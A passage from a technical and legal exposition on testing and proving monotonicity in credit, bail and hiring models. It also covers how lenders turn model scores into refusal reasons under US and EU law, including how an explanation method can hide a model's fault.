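They also produce false alarms, such as the 10.8 per cent of SHAP checks on age that failed in the constrained models. This figure is hard to interpret because the main text never defines a "SHAP violation". It describes only the correlation, which cannot yield a percentage of individual checks. The figure may be the share of patients whose attribution for age has the wrong sign, given whether their age is above or below average. A monotone model can easily fail that check, as the earlier model did when a candidate with more experience than average received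 an attribution of −0.14. Alternatively, the figure may be how often the attribution fell when a patient's age was worsened by a step. The common version of SHAP satisfies demand monotonicity, so a monotone model would have had no such failures with it, and 10.8 per cent would point to a version that also uses correlations between features. Under either definition, the constrained models did not commit the reported violations.

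### A late payment that lowered the risk

Chen gives an example in which the direct test finds a violation and baseline Shapley misses it. The model is a neural network with one layer of ten neurons, trained without constraints on the Give Me Some Credit data. It predicts the probability that a borrower will fall seriously behind. The borrower has three payments at least 90 days late, one 60 to 89 days late and one 30 to 59 days late. Adding another payment 30 to 59 days late should not lower the predicted risk, but it lowered it by 0.015.

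The baseline Shapley attribution of that count went up anyway. Baseline Shapley averages the effect of the extra late payment over many contexts, from a borrower whose other features are all zero to the borrower's actual record. The direct test uses only the actual record. Eight of this borrower's nine features differ from the baseline of zero, so the actual record has a weight of one eighth in the average. The fall of 0.015 therefore lowered the attribution by only about 0.002, and rises in the other contexts outweighed it.

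The integrated gradients attribution did fall. But this can also happen with a monotone model, as in the example of experience and training, so the fall does not prove a violation. A developer who saw only the two explanations would have found one reassuring and the other ambiguous.

Integrated gradients did reveal another fault, because it gave the longest delays less attribution per payment than delays of 60 to 89 days. Somewhere between the baseline and this borrower, the network must therefore treat the longest delays as less serious. The direct test can also check for such cases by moving one payment from the count for a shorter delay to the count for a longer one and checking that the predicted risk does not fall.

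Chen concludes that explanations can help debug a model but that starting with a monotone model is better. The example concerns one borrower and one network, so it doesn't show how often baseline Shapley misses violations.

### Searching for people who are not in the data

The direct test can also miss violations that appear only when several features change. Suppose a model scores a candidate 50 with neither a degree nor a licence, 55 with just one of them, and 45 with both. Both individual curves rise for a candidate with neither. The score falls only when someone with one qualification adds the other, so the test misses the violation if nobody in the data has either.

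This happens in trained networks as well. Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, trained a network to predict reoffending from 13 features, four of which were supposed to be monotone. For one defendant, the curves for all four features looked right, but changing several of the features at once moved the prediction the wrong way. If those features are changed one at a time instead, at least one of the changes must also move the prediction the wrong way, but possibly for a person who is not in the data.

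A developer can search for such people. Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, use a method that only requires querying the model. They use the model to score a set of mostly random inputs, then train a single decision tree to imitate the scores. The tree is simple enough to write as a list of logical conditions, which they give to a solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy logical and arithmetic constraints. They use the solver to look for two people whose scores from the tree violate the rule. If the real model's scores for these two people also violate it, the search has succeeded. If not, they test variations on the pair, and if none of those violates the rule either, they add the new scores to the tree's training data and try again.

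A decision tree that grants loans illustrates the problem. It gives a high loan to an applicant with an income of 30,000 dollars and a contract length of 9, but only a medium loan to one with the same income and a contract length of 10. Nothing in the training data penalised longer contracts.

The evaluation covered 90 models, made by training nine kinds of model on each of ten datasets, with a limit of about 1,000 tests per model. The solver method found violations in 68 of them, compared with 58 for adaptive random testing, which spreads random tests as widely as possible, and 42 for ordinary random checks of the rule. The solver method was also the fastest on every model.

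Every reported violation is real, because the program confirms it on the model itself. But the search often missed violations. The two other methods found violations in nine of the 22 models where the solver method found none. The misses came from two datasets on which all the models predicted poorly, and the tree that imitated the models apparently made different errors than they did.

Two of the 68 were LightGBM models trained under monotonicity constraints, and neither rival method caught them. In theory, the constraints rule out such violations, so the software or its settings at the time were presumably at fault. This result is a good reason to test constrained models too.

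### Proving that there are no violations

To prove that a model is monotone, a developer has to rule out violations for every possible input. Liu and colleagues do this for a common type of neural network whose neurons each compute a weighted sum of their inputs and output zero if the sum is negative. Each neuron is then either on or off, and as long as none of them switches, the score is a straight-line function of the inputs. Take a network with two such neurons:

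2 × max(0, years) − 3 × max(0, years + 10 × licence − 30),

where years run from 0 to 25. An unlicensed candidate never turns the second neuron on, so each year adds two points. For a licensed candidate it comes on after 20 years, and from then on each year costs one point.

For a network with one layer of *n* neurons, the slope in the monotone feature ℓ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_\ell} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\, w_{i\ell}\, z_i,$$

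where *w*ᵢℓ is the weight of the feature in neuron *i*, *a*ᵢ is the weight of that neuron in the score, and *z*ᵢ is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. An optimisation program looks for the input that makes this slope as low as possible. In the example it would find −1, for a licensed candidate with more than 20 years. If the lowest slope is zero or more, the network is monotone in that feature for every input in the range, whether or not anyone like that is in the data.

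This kind of proof takes much longer as the number of neurons grows, because *n* neurons have up to 2ⁿ patterns of on and off. With 100 neurons, the check took less than four seconds on a computer with 48 cores. With about 1,000, an exact answer is impractical, but the program can stop early and report a value that the slope never falls below. If this value is zero or more, the proof is complete.

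For deeper networks, Liu and colleagues split the network into blocks of two layers and prove that each block is monotone. This is sufficient but not necessary for the whole network to be monotone, because two blocks that each reverse a feature's direction cancel out. Liu and colleagues therefore increase the penalty for wrong slopes during training until every block passes.

Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020), in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, use violations in two other ways. One is in training, where they use a solver to find the worst violation for each person in the data, add these cases with corrected labels, and train the model again. On four datasets this reduced the number of violations on test data by 62 per cent on average, but it did not guarantee that the model had none left.

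Their other method does give a guarantee, and it leaves the network as it is. When someone asks for a score, the solver looks at all copies of that person whose monotone features are the same or lower, and reports the highest score among them:

$$f^{u}(x) = \max\{f(x') : x'_S \le x_S \text{ and } x' = x \text{ on all other features}\}.$$

*S* is the set of monotone features. The corrected score can't fall when one of these features rises, because raising it only adds copies to the comparison. The search must cover all the monotone features together, since correcting each one separately can leave joint violations.

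The employer's model described earlier gave a score of 0.80 for 10 years of experience and 0.70 for 20. The correction raises the second candidate's score to 0.80. An alternative version takes the lowest score among copies of a candidate with the same or higher values, and would lower the first candidate's score to 0.70 instead. Both versions are monotone, but an employer who wants to remove a penalty on experience is unlikely to do so by lowering the less experienced candidate's score.

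On a dataset of cars, the correction added a few seconds to each prediction, while searching the whole model for the worst violation took 48 minutes for a single feature. The correction hardly changed prediction errors, but the delay it adds grows with the size of the network, which may matter to a lender that scores applicants in real time. The lender must also explain the corrected score, and an attribution computed from the original network would explain the uncorrected score instead.

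A proof of monotonicity must also hold for combinations of feature values that no real person could have, so a model can fail because of those alone. The proof also establishes only that the model's output moves in the required direction when a feature changes. As Tan points out, a monotone credit score can still be badly calibrated for some groups or make more errors about them.

### Language models that judge people

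Employers and lenders can also ask a language model for a judgement in plain words. Nobody knows how to impose a monotonicity constraint on such a model the way boosted-tree software does, and these models are far too large for formal proofs, so testing is the main option.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) ran an early test in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo the criminal records of 1,560 real suspects and asked whether each should get bail. For every suspect, they also made five copies with a better record and five with a worse one by changing the charge or the number of earlier offences. They asked about bail rather than the risk of reoffending because an extra crime might conceivably lower that risk, but they consider it clearly unfair to grant someone bail because of an extra crime.

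In 78 cases, or 5 per cent, the answers moved the wrong way. Fluri and colleagues describe these in the main text as refusals of bail that changed when the record got worse, but their appendix shows that most involved an answer of "undecided" and only ten were flips between yes and no. They argue that in real use it is unacceptable for even one defendant to be better off with more crimes, which is the deontological view of such rules. They suggest violations were rare because each case had only a handful of features.

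They also warn that passing such tests guarantees nothing. In their experiments with a chess program, a guided search found up to nine times as many inconsistencies as random testing.

Testing a language model raises problems that testing a credit model doesn't, including randomness. A single pair proves a violation only if the model always gives the same person the same score, and language models often don't. *Can AI Judge You?*, the 2026 hiring audit described earlier, therefore ran each evaluation 20 times. A rule for such a model has to apply to its average score or its probability of giving a favourable answer.

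Keeping everything else equal is also harder in a text. The audit started with one résumé for each of 14 jobs, each meeting all the job's requirements, and changed only the passages that gave evidence of particular qualifications. Removing a required qualification should not help a candidate, and adding a preferred one should not hurt. There were 15 versions of each résumé, 210 in all. Fifteen experts judged which version was stronger and agreed with the intended order 81 per cent of the time on average. Some apparent violations could therefore be reasonable disagreements about what makes a better candidate.

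A third problem is that the order of two résumés can affect the choice between them, as the audit found. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) avoids this by scoring each résumé separately and comparing the scores afterwards. It measures validity as the share of pairs in which the stronger candidate gets the higher score:

$$\text{Validity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(i,j)} \mathbb{1}[s_i > s_j].$$

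This validity measure counts a tie as a failure, although an ordinary monotonicity rule allows ties. If a model ranks 70 pairs out of 100 correctly, ties 25 and reverses 5, its validity is 70 per cent but its violation rate is only 5 per cent. The violation rate is the one to use for checking whether the model penalises good attributes.

Ties matter in practice because language models often give the same output when the input changes. For a software engineering job, the hiring audit reports that MiniMax-M3 gave the basic résumé an average score of 72.0 out of 100. The score fell to 59.5 without three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 with three preferred ones, as it should. But when the same model had to answer only "shortlist" or "reject", it shortlisted every version every time. Those answers satisfy the monotonicity rule but don't help an employer choose between the candidates.

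Irrelevant details can also outweigh qualifications. GPT-OSS-120B first scored two résumés that differed only in surname at 85 each. After the researchers removed the same two qualifications from both, it scored one at 55 and the other at 78. The researchers picked out this extreme case afterwards, and their audit found no overall bias for or against either group of surnames. Even so, the case shows why a tester should not rely on a single comparison.

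In lending, a test can sometimes compare a single prediction with a recorded outcome instead of comparing two scores. *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026) has a language model predict what would have happened to real loans at other interest rates. It proposes two rules for judging the answers: a borrower who defaulted would also have defaulted at a higher rate, and a borrower who repaid in full would also have done so at a lower one. But the rules concern the terms of the loan, so a model could follow both and still penalise a borrower for a higher income.

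## The reasons given to people who are refused

Refused applicants usually can't test the model that scored them. Instead, they get a letter with a few reason codes, which are short reasons for a refusal or low score, such as "length of employment" or "number of recent credit inquiries". The lender chooses these codes from the model's features, often with an attribution method. The letter can be accurate about the model and still mislead the applicant about how to improve their score.

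### From a score to a letter

A lender can turn a score into reason codes in four steps:

1. Choose a reference applicant to serve as the baseline. This can be an invented person with the best possible value of every feature, a typical approved applicant, or an average over many people.
2. Calculate how many points the refused applicant lost on each feature compared with the reference. An additive model gives these numbers directly, while a model with interactions needs a method such as baseline Shapley.
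3. Rank the features by points lost.
4. Translate the top four or so into standard phrases and print them.

When the reference has the best value of every feature, the method is called "points below maximum". *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (McBurnett, Turner and colleagues, 2021) describes it as an industry standard.

Suppose a lender adds up points for three features and approves anyone who scores at least 80:

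| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Years in current job | under 2: 10; 2 to 4: 30; 5 or more: 15 |
| Late payments in the past year | none: 30; one: 20; two or more: 10 |
| Share of credit card limit in use | under 30%: 40; 30 to 60%: 32; over 60%: 20 |

An applicant who has held the same job for eight years, has made one late payment and uses 40 per cent of the card limit scores 15 + 20 + 32 = 67. This applicant falls short of the maximum by 15 points on employment, 10 on late payments and 8 on card use. The letter therefore lists "length of employment", "late payments" and "use of credit limit", in that order.

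All three reasons are true, but almost anyone would take the first to mean that eight years is too short. The applicant therefore decides to stay in the job, which will never add a point, because the model penalises long service. Changing jobs would be worse at first, since it would cut the employment points from 15 to 10 for two years. Waiting until the late payment drops out of the count and bringing card use below 30 per cent would work, because together they raise the score to 85.

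Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, describe a model that favours people with two to four years in their job over people with five or more. They point out that an applicant given a reason such as "length of employment" can't tell from it whether the value was too high or too low. Unless the model is monotone, even an applicant who knows the right direction can end up worse off by stopping too early or going too far.

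Now suppose the lender trains the model under a monotonicity constraint, and everyone with at least two years in their job gets 25 points. The applicant scores 77 and is still refused. But the letter now lists only late payments and card use, and improving either one would raise the score enough for approval, to 87 or 85. The constraint means that a longer time in the job can't lower the score, though it doesn't guarantee that following the letter's advice will lead to a loan.

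### What American law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the act through Regulation B. Section 1002.9(b) of the regulation requires the reasons to be specific, and saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

Under *Comment for 1002.9*, the CFPB's official interpretation of this section, a lender must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal, and these must accurately describe factors it actually considered or scored. It may not leave out any principal reason, even one whose connection with creditworthiness an applicant may not see, such as the age of a car. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a lender that uses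 a credit score to disclose the key factors behind that score, but those factors don't replace the reasons for the refusal.

However, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the CFPB says a letter may give "length of residence" as a reason instead of "too short a period of residence". The letter about the eight-year employee therefore complies. The attribution behind it was right, but the violation is still missed because the letter doesn't state the direction of the factor's effect.

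Regulation B also contains something close to a monotonicity rule for age. A scoring system may use age, but it may not assign a negative value to the age of elderly applicants, defined as those aged 62 or older. A value is negative if it is less favourable than the one for the younger age group that the lender treats best, or less favourable than the lender's experience warrants. A model that gives 20 points at age 30, 30 points at 50 and 25 points at 70 breaks the rule. A model that gives 20 points at 30, 15 at 40 and 30 at 70 passes the comparison with younger groups, even though the score drops from age 30 to age 40.

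A small example by Cheon and colleagues shows how a model can break this rule. In their invented data, the most accurate model approves people under 60 who have at least $60,000 in savings and refuses everyone aged 60 or over, whatever their savings. It follows the majority outcome in each group. A lender could not lawfully use it on applicants aged 62 or older.

In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular stating that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to decisions made with complex algorithms. It issued another in 2023 and withdrew both in 2025. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the withdrawal did not affect the statute or the official interpretation of Regulation B. A lender must still give accurate and specific reasons, whatever kind of model it uses.

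According to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a new rule removed the "effects test" for discrimination from Regulation B on 21 July 2026. Under that test, a neutral practice could be unlawful because of its effects on a protected group. The rule kept the notice requirements and the ban on treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. One purpose of the notices is to discourage such treatment by making lenders state their reasons. Because claims under Regulation B can no longer be based on group effects, evidence about why a lender refused a particular person is likely to matter more.

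### Which reference applicant?

The CFPB allows a lender to select reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants. The lender can also use any other method that gives substantially similar results. But the two comparisons can produce different reasons. The table shows how many points the eight-year employee loses under the original model when measured against each of three references. The averages behind the last two columns are made up for the example.

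| Feature | Compared with the best possible record | Compared with applicants near the pass mark | Compared with all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of employment | 15 | 5 | −1 |
| Late payments | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Card use | 8 | 2 | 1 |

Employment is the main reason in the first column and the second reason in the next. It isn't a reason in the last column, because this applicant gets 15 points for employment and the average applicant gets 14.

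Researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo developed a procedure to explain refusals by models whose features interact. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) compare the refused applicant with a reference applicant whom the model would approve, and use baseline Shapley to divide the difference in predicted risk among the features. The bank later filed a patent application for the procedure.

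They tested it on simulated records of 50,000 credit card customers, designed to resemble real ones. They trained a neural network on ten features and constrained six of them to be monotone. Its AUC on test data was 0.797, compared with 0.787 for an unconstrained network. The lender in their example refuses anyone with a predicted default risk above 25 per cent. The reference applicant has a predicted risk of 1.6 per cent, and the two refused applicants have 29.4 and 85.8 per cent.

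Several features measured nearly the same thing, such as inquiries over the past 12 months and over the past 24. Nair and colleagues therefore combined related features before computing the attributions. These are in log-odds, a scale on which higher numbers mean higher risk:

| Group of features | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 1.925 | 1.785 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 1.173 | 0 |
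| Overdue accounts | 0 | 4.476 |
| Balances owed | 0.126 | −0.328 |
| Share of credit limits in use | 0.018 | −0.018 |

The first applicant's letter would list a short credit history and then recent inquiries, and the second applicant's would list overdue accounts and then a short credit history. These are sensible reasons, and the constraints ensure that a longer history, fewer inquiries or fewer overdue accounts would not count against either applicant.

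The second applicant owes much more than the reference applicant, yet the attribution for balances is negative, which means it lowers the predicted risk. Because the method uses a single reference, this is possible only if the network's predicted risk falls somewhere as balances rise. Nair and colleagues had left balances unconstrained, and the pattern may be reasonable, for instance if people with large balances often have mortgages that they pay reliably. But the refusal letter would never mention it, because the letter lists only what counted against the applicant, so refusal letters are a poor place for a lender to look for violations of a norm that more debt must not improve a score.

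Shanklin and colleagues object to the choice of reference in this example. A refusal letter should explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, so the natural comparison is with someone who only just qualifies. The reference, with a risk of 1.6 per cent, is far safer than that. The first applicant missed the cut-off by only 0.22 on the log-odds scale, but the attributions explain a gap of 3.24. Without the recent inquiries, the applicant would probably have qualified, but the letter first lists the short credit history, which takes years to improve.

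Nair and colleagues discuss using the nearest point at which the model would approve the applicant. They worry that this point's position is uncertain because the model is fitted to a sample of data, and that a lender would find it hard to justify a different reference point for each customer. Both difficulties are real, but a lender could avoid the second by using the average of applicants near the pass mark, as the CFPB suggests.

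Even with a good reference, baseline Shapley may not select the most useful reasons. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high card use together add 4 to an applicant's log-odds of default, but neither adds anything without the other. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5, whatever the other features are.

| Feature | Baseline Shapley | Improvement if only this feature is corrected |
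|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High card use | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A letter with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. If the record of card use is wrong, nothing in the letter would lead the applicant to check it, although correcting it would help more than correcting either named feature. Ranking features by how much each correction helps wouldn't fully solve this. If the penalty applied whenever *either* the credit history or card use was bad, correcting only one would leave the penalty in place, so neither would seem to matter. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice open. A letter with four reasons would avoid the problem here, but credit models usually have many more than four features.

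### The Equifax study

The study by McBurnett and colleagues is the most direct evidence of what happens to reason codes without constraints. The researchers worked for Equifax, a credit bureau that collects people's borrowing records and sells scores based on them. They had a commercial interest in the outcome because they compared several alternatives with NeuroDecision, Equifax's own neural network, which it trains under monotonicity constraints. None of the research models went into production.

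The first comparison used a logistic regression, built on the same 30 features, as a substitute to explain a NeuroDecision neural network. The two models often produced different scores. Consumers who scored 400 on the network scored anywhere from 348 to 563 on the substitute. For 95 per cent of consumers, the top reasons from the two models differed in content or order. For one consumer, the network's main reason was the number of debts in collection. The substitute's main reason was card use, which was not among the network's top four, so a consumer who acted on it might have gained nothing.

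This is a strong argument against substitute models, because the law requires the reasons behind the actual decision. But the 95 per cent figure exaggerates how misleading the letters would be, since it counts lists that contain the same reasons in a different order. Four reasons can be ordered in 24 ways, and many consumers wouldn't act differently if the second and third were swapped. McBurnett and colleagues describe a third consumer as completely misled, because the two lists had no reason in common. Yet one list included "30 Days Delinquency Occurrences" and the other "Number of Accounts 30 Days Delinquent", which most people would take to mean much the same thing.

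They then compared a NeuroDecision model for high-risk car loans with an unconstrained network that used the same 56 features. The reason codes differed 99.79 per cent of the time. Two models that score people differently should give different reasons, and each list can be correct for its own model, so this difference alone doesn't count against the unconstrained network.

The researchers found better evidence by testing the model directly. They varied only the total amount past due for a single consumer, and the unconstrained network's score rose as that amount rose. They attribute this to overlap between features, but whatever the cause, the model itself violates monotonicity.

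Finally, they applied SHAP with a near-perfect record as the reference. For the constrained models, every attribution in their examples was negative or zero, so each feature either lowered the consumer's score or made no difference. In the unconstrained network for car loans, however, one consumer still owed almost all of an instalment loan, and this debt raised the score more than any other feature. In an unconstrained boosted-tree model for a European lender, the largest positive attribution for one consumer went to the ratio of loan payments to income, so the score rose because the loan was harder to afford. This model was about as accurate as the constrained one, with Gini coefficients of 0.424 and 0.421 respectively (a measure of how well a score separates people who default from people who don't).

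With a single reference, a positive attribution for a heavier burden than the reference's proves that the model really does violate monotonicity. McBurnett and colleagues call these explanations illogical, but in the European example the explanation seems to have been accurate and the model illogical. They come close to this view when they conclude that the problem is how developers build a model, not how they explain it.

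What the consumer sees depends on how the lender ranks the features. If the lender ranks them by the size of their effect on the score and ignores the sign, the letter names the large instalment debt as the main reason for the refusal. If the consumer then pays it down, the score falls. If the lender ranks the features by points lost, as the four steps above require, the letter omits the debt, and nobody outside the lender learns that the debt raises the score.

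The study's conclusion also overstates the benefit of constrained models by claiming that consumers who respond to the reasons will always improve their scores. A monotone score can stay flat, and real actions often change several features at once.

### Reasons that lead nowhere

Barocas and colleagues give an example of such an action. A lender writes to an applicant that their income is too low, so the applicant moves to a better-paid job. Their income rises, but their length of employment, which the letter didn't mention, drops to zero, and the lender refuses the new application. A lender can't easily prevent this by giving better advice, because it doesn't know whether the applicant would raise their income by changing jobs, waiting for a raise or working longer hours. Learning enough about each applicant's life to find out would seriously invade their privacy.

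Cheon and colleagues measured how often reason codes point to something that would work. Their responsiveness score for a feature is the share of the possible changes to it that would lead to approval:

$$\mu_j(x) = \frac{\text{reachable records with feature } j \text{ changed that the model approves}}{\text{all reachable records with feature } j \text{ changed}}.$$

"Reachable" excludes changes that nobody can make, such as becoming younger. In their earlier example of an applicant with three loans, two of the three possible changes to the number of loans lead to approval, so this feature's score is 2/3. Finding a guarantor would always lead to approval, so its score is 1.

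A logistic regression refused 56.1 per cent of the 5,842 people in a credit dataset. Of those refused, 41.0 per cent could have gained approval by changing a single feature, 36.8 per cent would have had to change at least two, and 22.2 per cent had no route to approval. Cheon and colleagues then used SHAP and LIME to list up to four top features for each person. In 77.3 per cent of the SHAP lists and 92.7 per cent of the LIME lists, no change to a single listed feature would have led to approval.

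Much of this failure comes from the model rather than the explanations. For 59.0 per cent of the people refused, no feature would have been enough by itself, whatever the explanation listed. Among the rest, SHAP missed every useful feature for about 45 per cent and LIME for about 82 per cent. These results are still poor, and non-monotonicity did not cause them, because logistic regression is linear.

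A nonlinear model can also refuse applicants whom it would have approved with worse finances. Cheon and colleagues trained boosted trees without constraints on the Give Me Some Credit data and examined the 23,459 people whom the model refused. One of them used 99 per cent of their available credit. The model would have approved them at 66 per cent, refused them at 55 per cent, and approved them again below about 50 per cent. For another applicant, who earned $4,100 a month, the only change in income that would have led to approval was a drop of at least $581. Income appeared as a reason in 48.1 per cent of the lists produced with SHAP.

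In 2019 Barocas and colleagues used advice to earn less money as a hypothetical example, but thought it unrealistic that an actual credit model would learn such a pattern or be allowed to. Cheon and colleagues' research model shows that ordinary training on credit data can produce such a pattern, though not that lenders use models like this. Fewer than 7 per cent of the lists from SHAP or LIME contained even one feature that would lead to approval if it were changed by any amount beyond some threshold in the direction most people would expect.

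They propose listing only responsive features. In the first experiment, this would give useful reasons to 41.0 per cent of the people refused and no ordinary reasons to the rest. They regard giving no ordinary reasons in those cases as a protection because it avoids false hope. They also suggest telling developers or regulators about applicants who have no route to approval. American lenders couldn't use such a list as the whole notice, though, because Regulation B requires the principal reasons for every refusal, whether or not the applicant can do anything about them.

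That requirement makes sense because advice about what to change is different from a justification of the decision, as Barocas and colleagues point out. Someone refused mainly because of a feature they can't change is entitled to know it, and may want to contest the decision. If a letter mentions only what the applicant could change, they might not learn that the decision depended mostly on age. A lender could give both kinds of information, starting with the principal reasons and then separately suggesting a change that it has tested on the model. The responsiveness score alone isn't a good guide to which change to suggest, because it counts easy and difficult changes equally.

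### What European law requires

European law doesn't prescribe a list of four reasons. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) found no general right to an explanation in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and wrote that the Court of Justice would have to settle what the regulation requires for automated decisions. The Court settled an important part of this on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22).

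A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that a person in this position has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it could be sufficient to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

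An explanation of the kind the Court suggested can reveal a violation that an American letter leaves out. The eight-year employee would have scored 82 and been approved with only three years in the job. A lender that said this would disclose that its model penalises long service. But the judgment doesn't require lenders to report every change that would have led to approval, so the lender could instead say that the applicant would have been approved with no late payments and lower card use, which is also true but doesn't reveal the penalty.

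The new Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) adds rights specific to lending, and member states must apply their versions of it from 20 November 2026. Under Article 18, when a lender assesses creditworthiness with automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for human intervention, which includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment and of the logic and risks of the automated processing. The consumer can also state their own view and ask the lender to review the decision. The directive doesn't specify an attribution method or a reference applicant.

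Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions based on certain high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring of individuals. It grants a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and of the "main elements" of the decision (quoted in Cheon et al.). Its original start date was 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, with those for credit scoring now starting on 2 December 2027.

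It isn't clear whether the postponement covers Article 86, which is in a different chapter from those duties. A refused applicant could argue that the Article 86 right already applies. A lender could reply that the right depends on a system being classified as high-risk, and that this classification has no effect before December 2027. The dispute may matter little for credit, because Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive now provide much of it.

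### Disclose, fix or hide

Suppose the lender prepares the letter for the eight-year employee and sees that long service lowered the applicant's score by 15 points. It should first run the direct test on length of employment. If the test showed that the model did not penalise long service, the lender could legitimately correct the explanation by changing the attribution method. Conditional Shapley, for example, might show a penalty that comes only from correlations between features. But here the model does penalise long service, so the lender can disclose the violation, fix the model or choose a method that hides it.

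Honesty requires the lender at least to disclose the reason. To be useful, the disclosure should go beyond the American rule and state the direction of the effect, for example "more than four years in your current job lowered your score". The applicant then knows not to expect a reward for staying and has good grounds for a complaint. But disclosure alone leaves the applicant refused for a reason that the lender can hardly defend. It could also encourage people to change jobs to improve their credit scores, which would be bad advice even if their scores eventually rose.

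Lenders can remove the cause of unreasonable explanations by constraining the model. On most of the credit datasets discussed earlier, constraints reduce accuracy only slightly, so lenders seldom have a strong reason to keep a model that violates the expected directions. Nair and colleagues argue that every credit model should follow these directions, because otherwise its refusals can't have reasonable explanations. They also want models to be continuous, and object that tree models can give different scores to two nearly identical applicants. This second requirement is less convincing, because any pass mark separates some nearly identical applicants, even if the score is continuous.

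A corrected model doesn't change why the lender refused someone last week. The letter must describe the model that made the decision, unless the lender rescores the applicant and makes a new decision based on the result. The fair course is to rescore everyone the old model refused. In the example, the eight-year employee would still fall short at 77 points, but would get reasons that work. An otherwise identical applicant without the late payment had 77 points under the old model and would have 87 under the new one, so the lender owes that person a loan offer as well as a better letter.

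The lender can hide the violation without making a false statement by using all applicants as the reference, which removes employment from the reasons. The CFPB lists this method as acceptable. The rule against leaving out a principal reason gives limited protection, because the method helps determine which reasons count as principal. The lender could also hide the violation by combining employment with other features in a broad factor called "personal stability", where those features offset the penalty.

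Bordt and colleagues argue that this freedom makes post-hoc explanations unsuitable when the explainer and the recipient have opposing interests. A lender that expects a challenge has little incentive to choose the explanation most useful to the challenger, and it can choose among many without tampering with anything. Bordt and colleagues identify four choices that affect the explanation: the explanation method, its settings, the model and the reference data. In one experiment, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, yet their SHAP explanations could differ even for a person who got the same prediction from both. In another, changing the reference data from one group to the whole population moved almost all of the attribution from one feature to the other. For each person in a German credit dataset, they found more than 100 different sets of changes that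 would have altered the decision.

Bordt and colleagues recommend that outside examiners ignore the lender's explanations and query the model directly. This is good advice for finding violations, and the cancer and credit models in the previous section support it. They also say that explanations are useless once an examiner can query the model. That may be true for the examiner, but an applicant can't query the model and can still use an explanation. For example, a letter that mentions late payments gives someone who has never paid late a reason to check their credit record, even if the lender chose the explanation method that suited it best.

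People who explain a model's decisions may also have an interest in disclosing its faults. Equifax sells a constrained model, so it had a strong incentive to publicise embarrassing explanations of unconstrained ones. The faults it reported were still informative, but its researchers chose which consumers to show, so the examples don't indicate how common the faults are.

A lender that wants others to trust its reasons can choose the explanation method and the reference applicant before seeing any results, use them for everyone, and record why it makes any later change. The initial choice could still be a bad one, so an outside examiner needs to be able to run the model. For the eight-year employee, one query would be enough to show that the same applicant with three years in the job scores 82 instead of 67.
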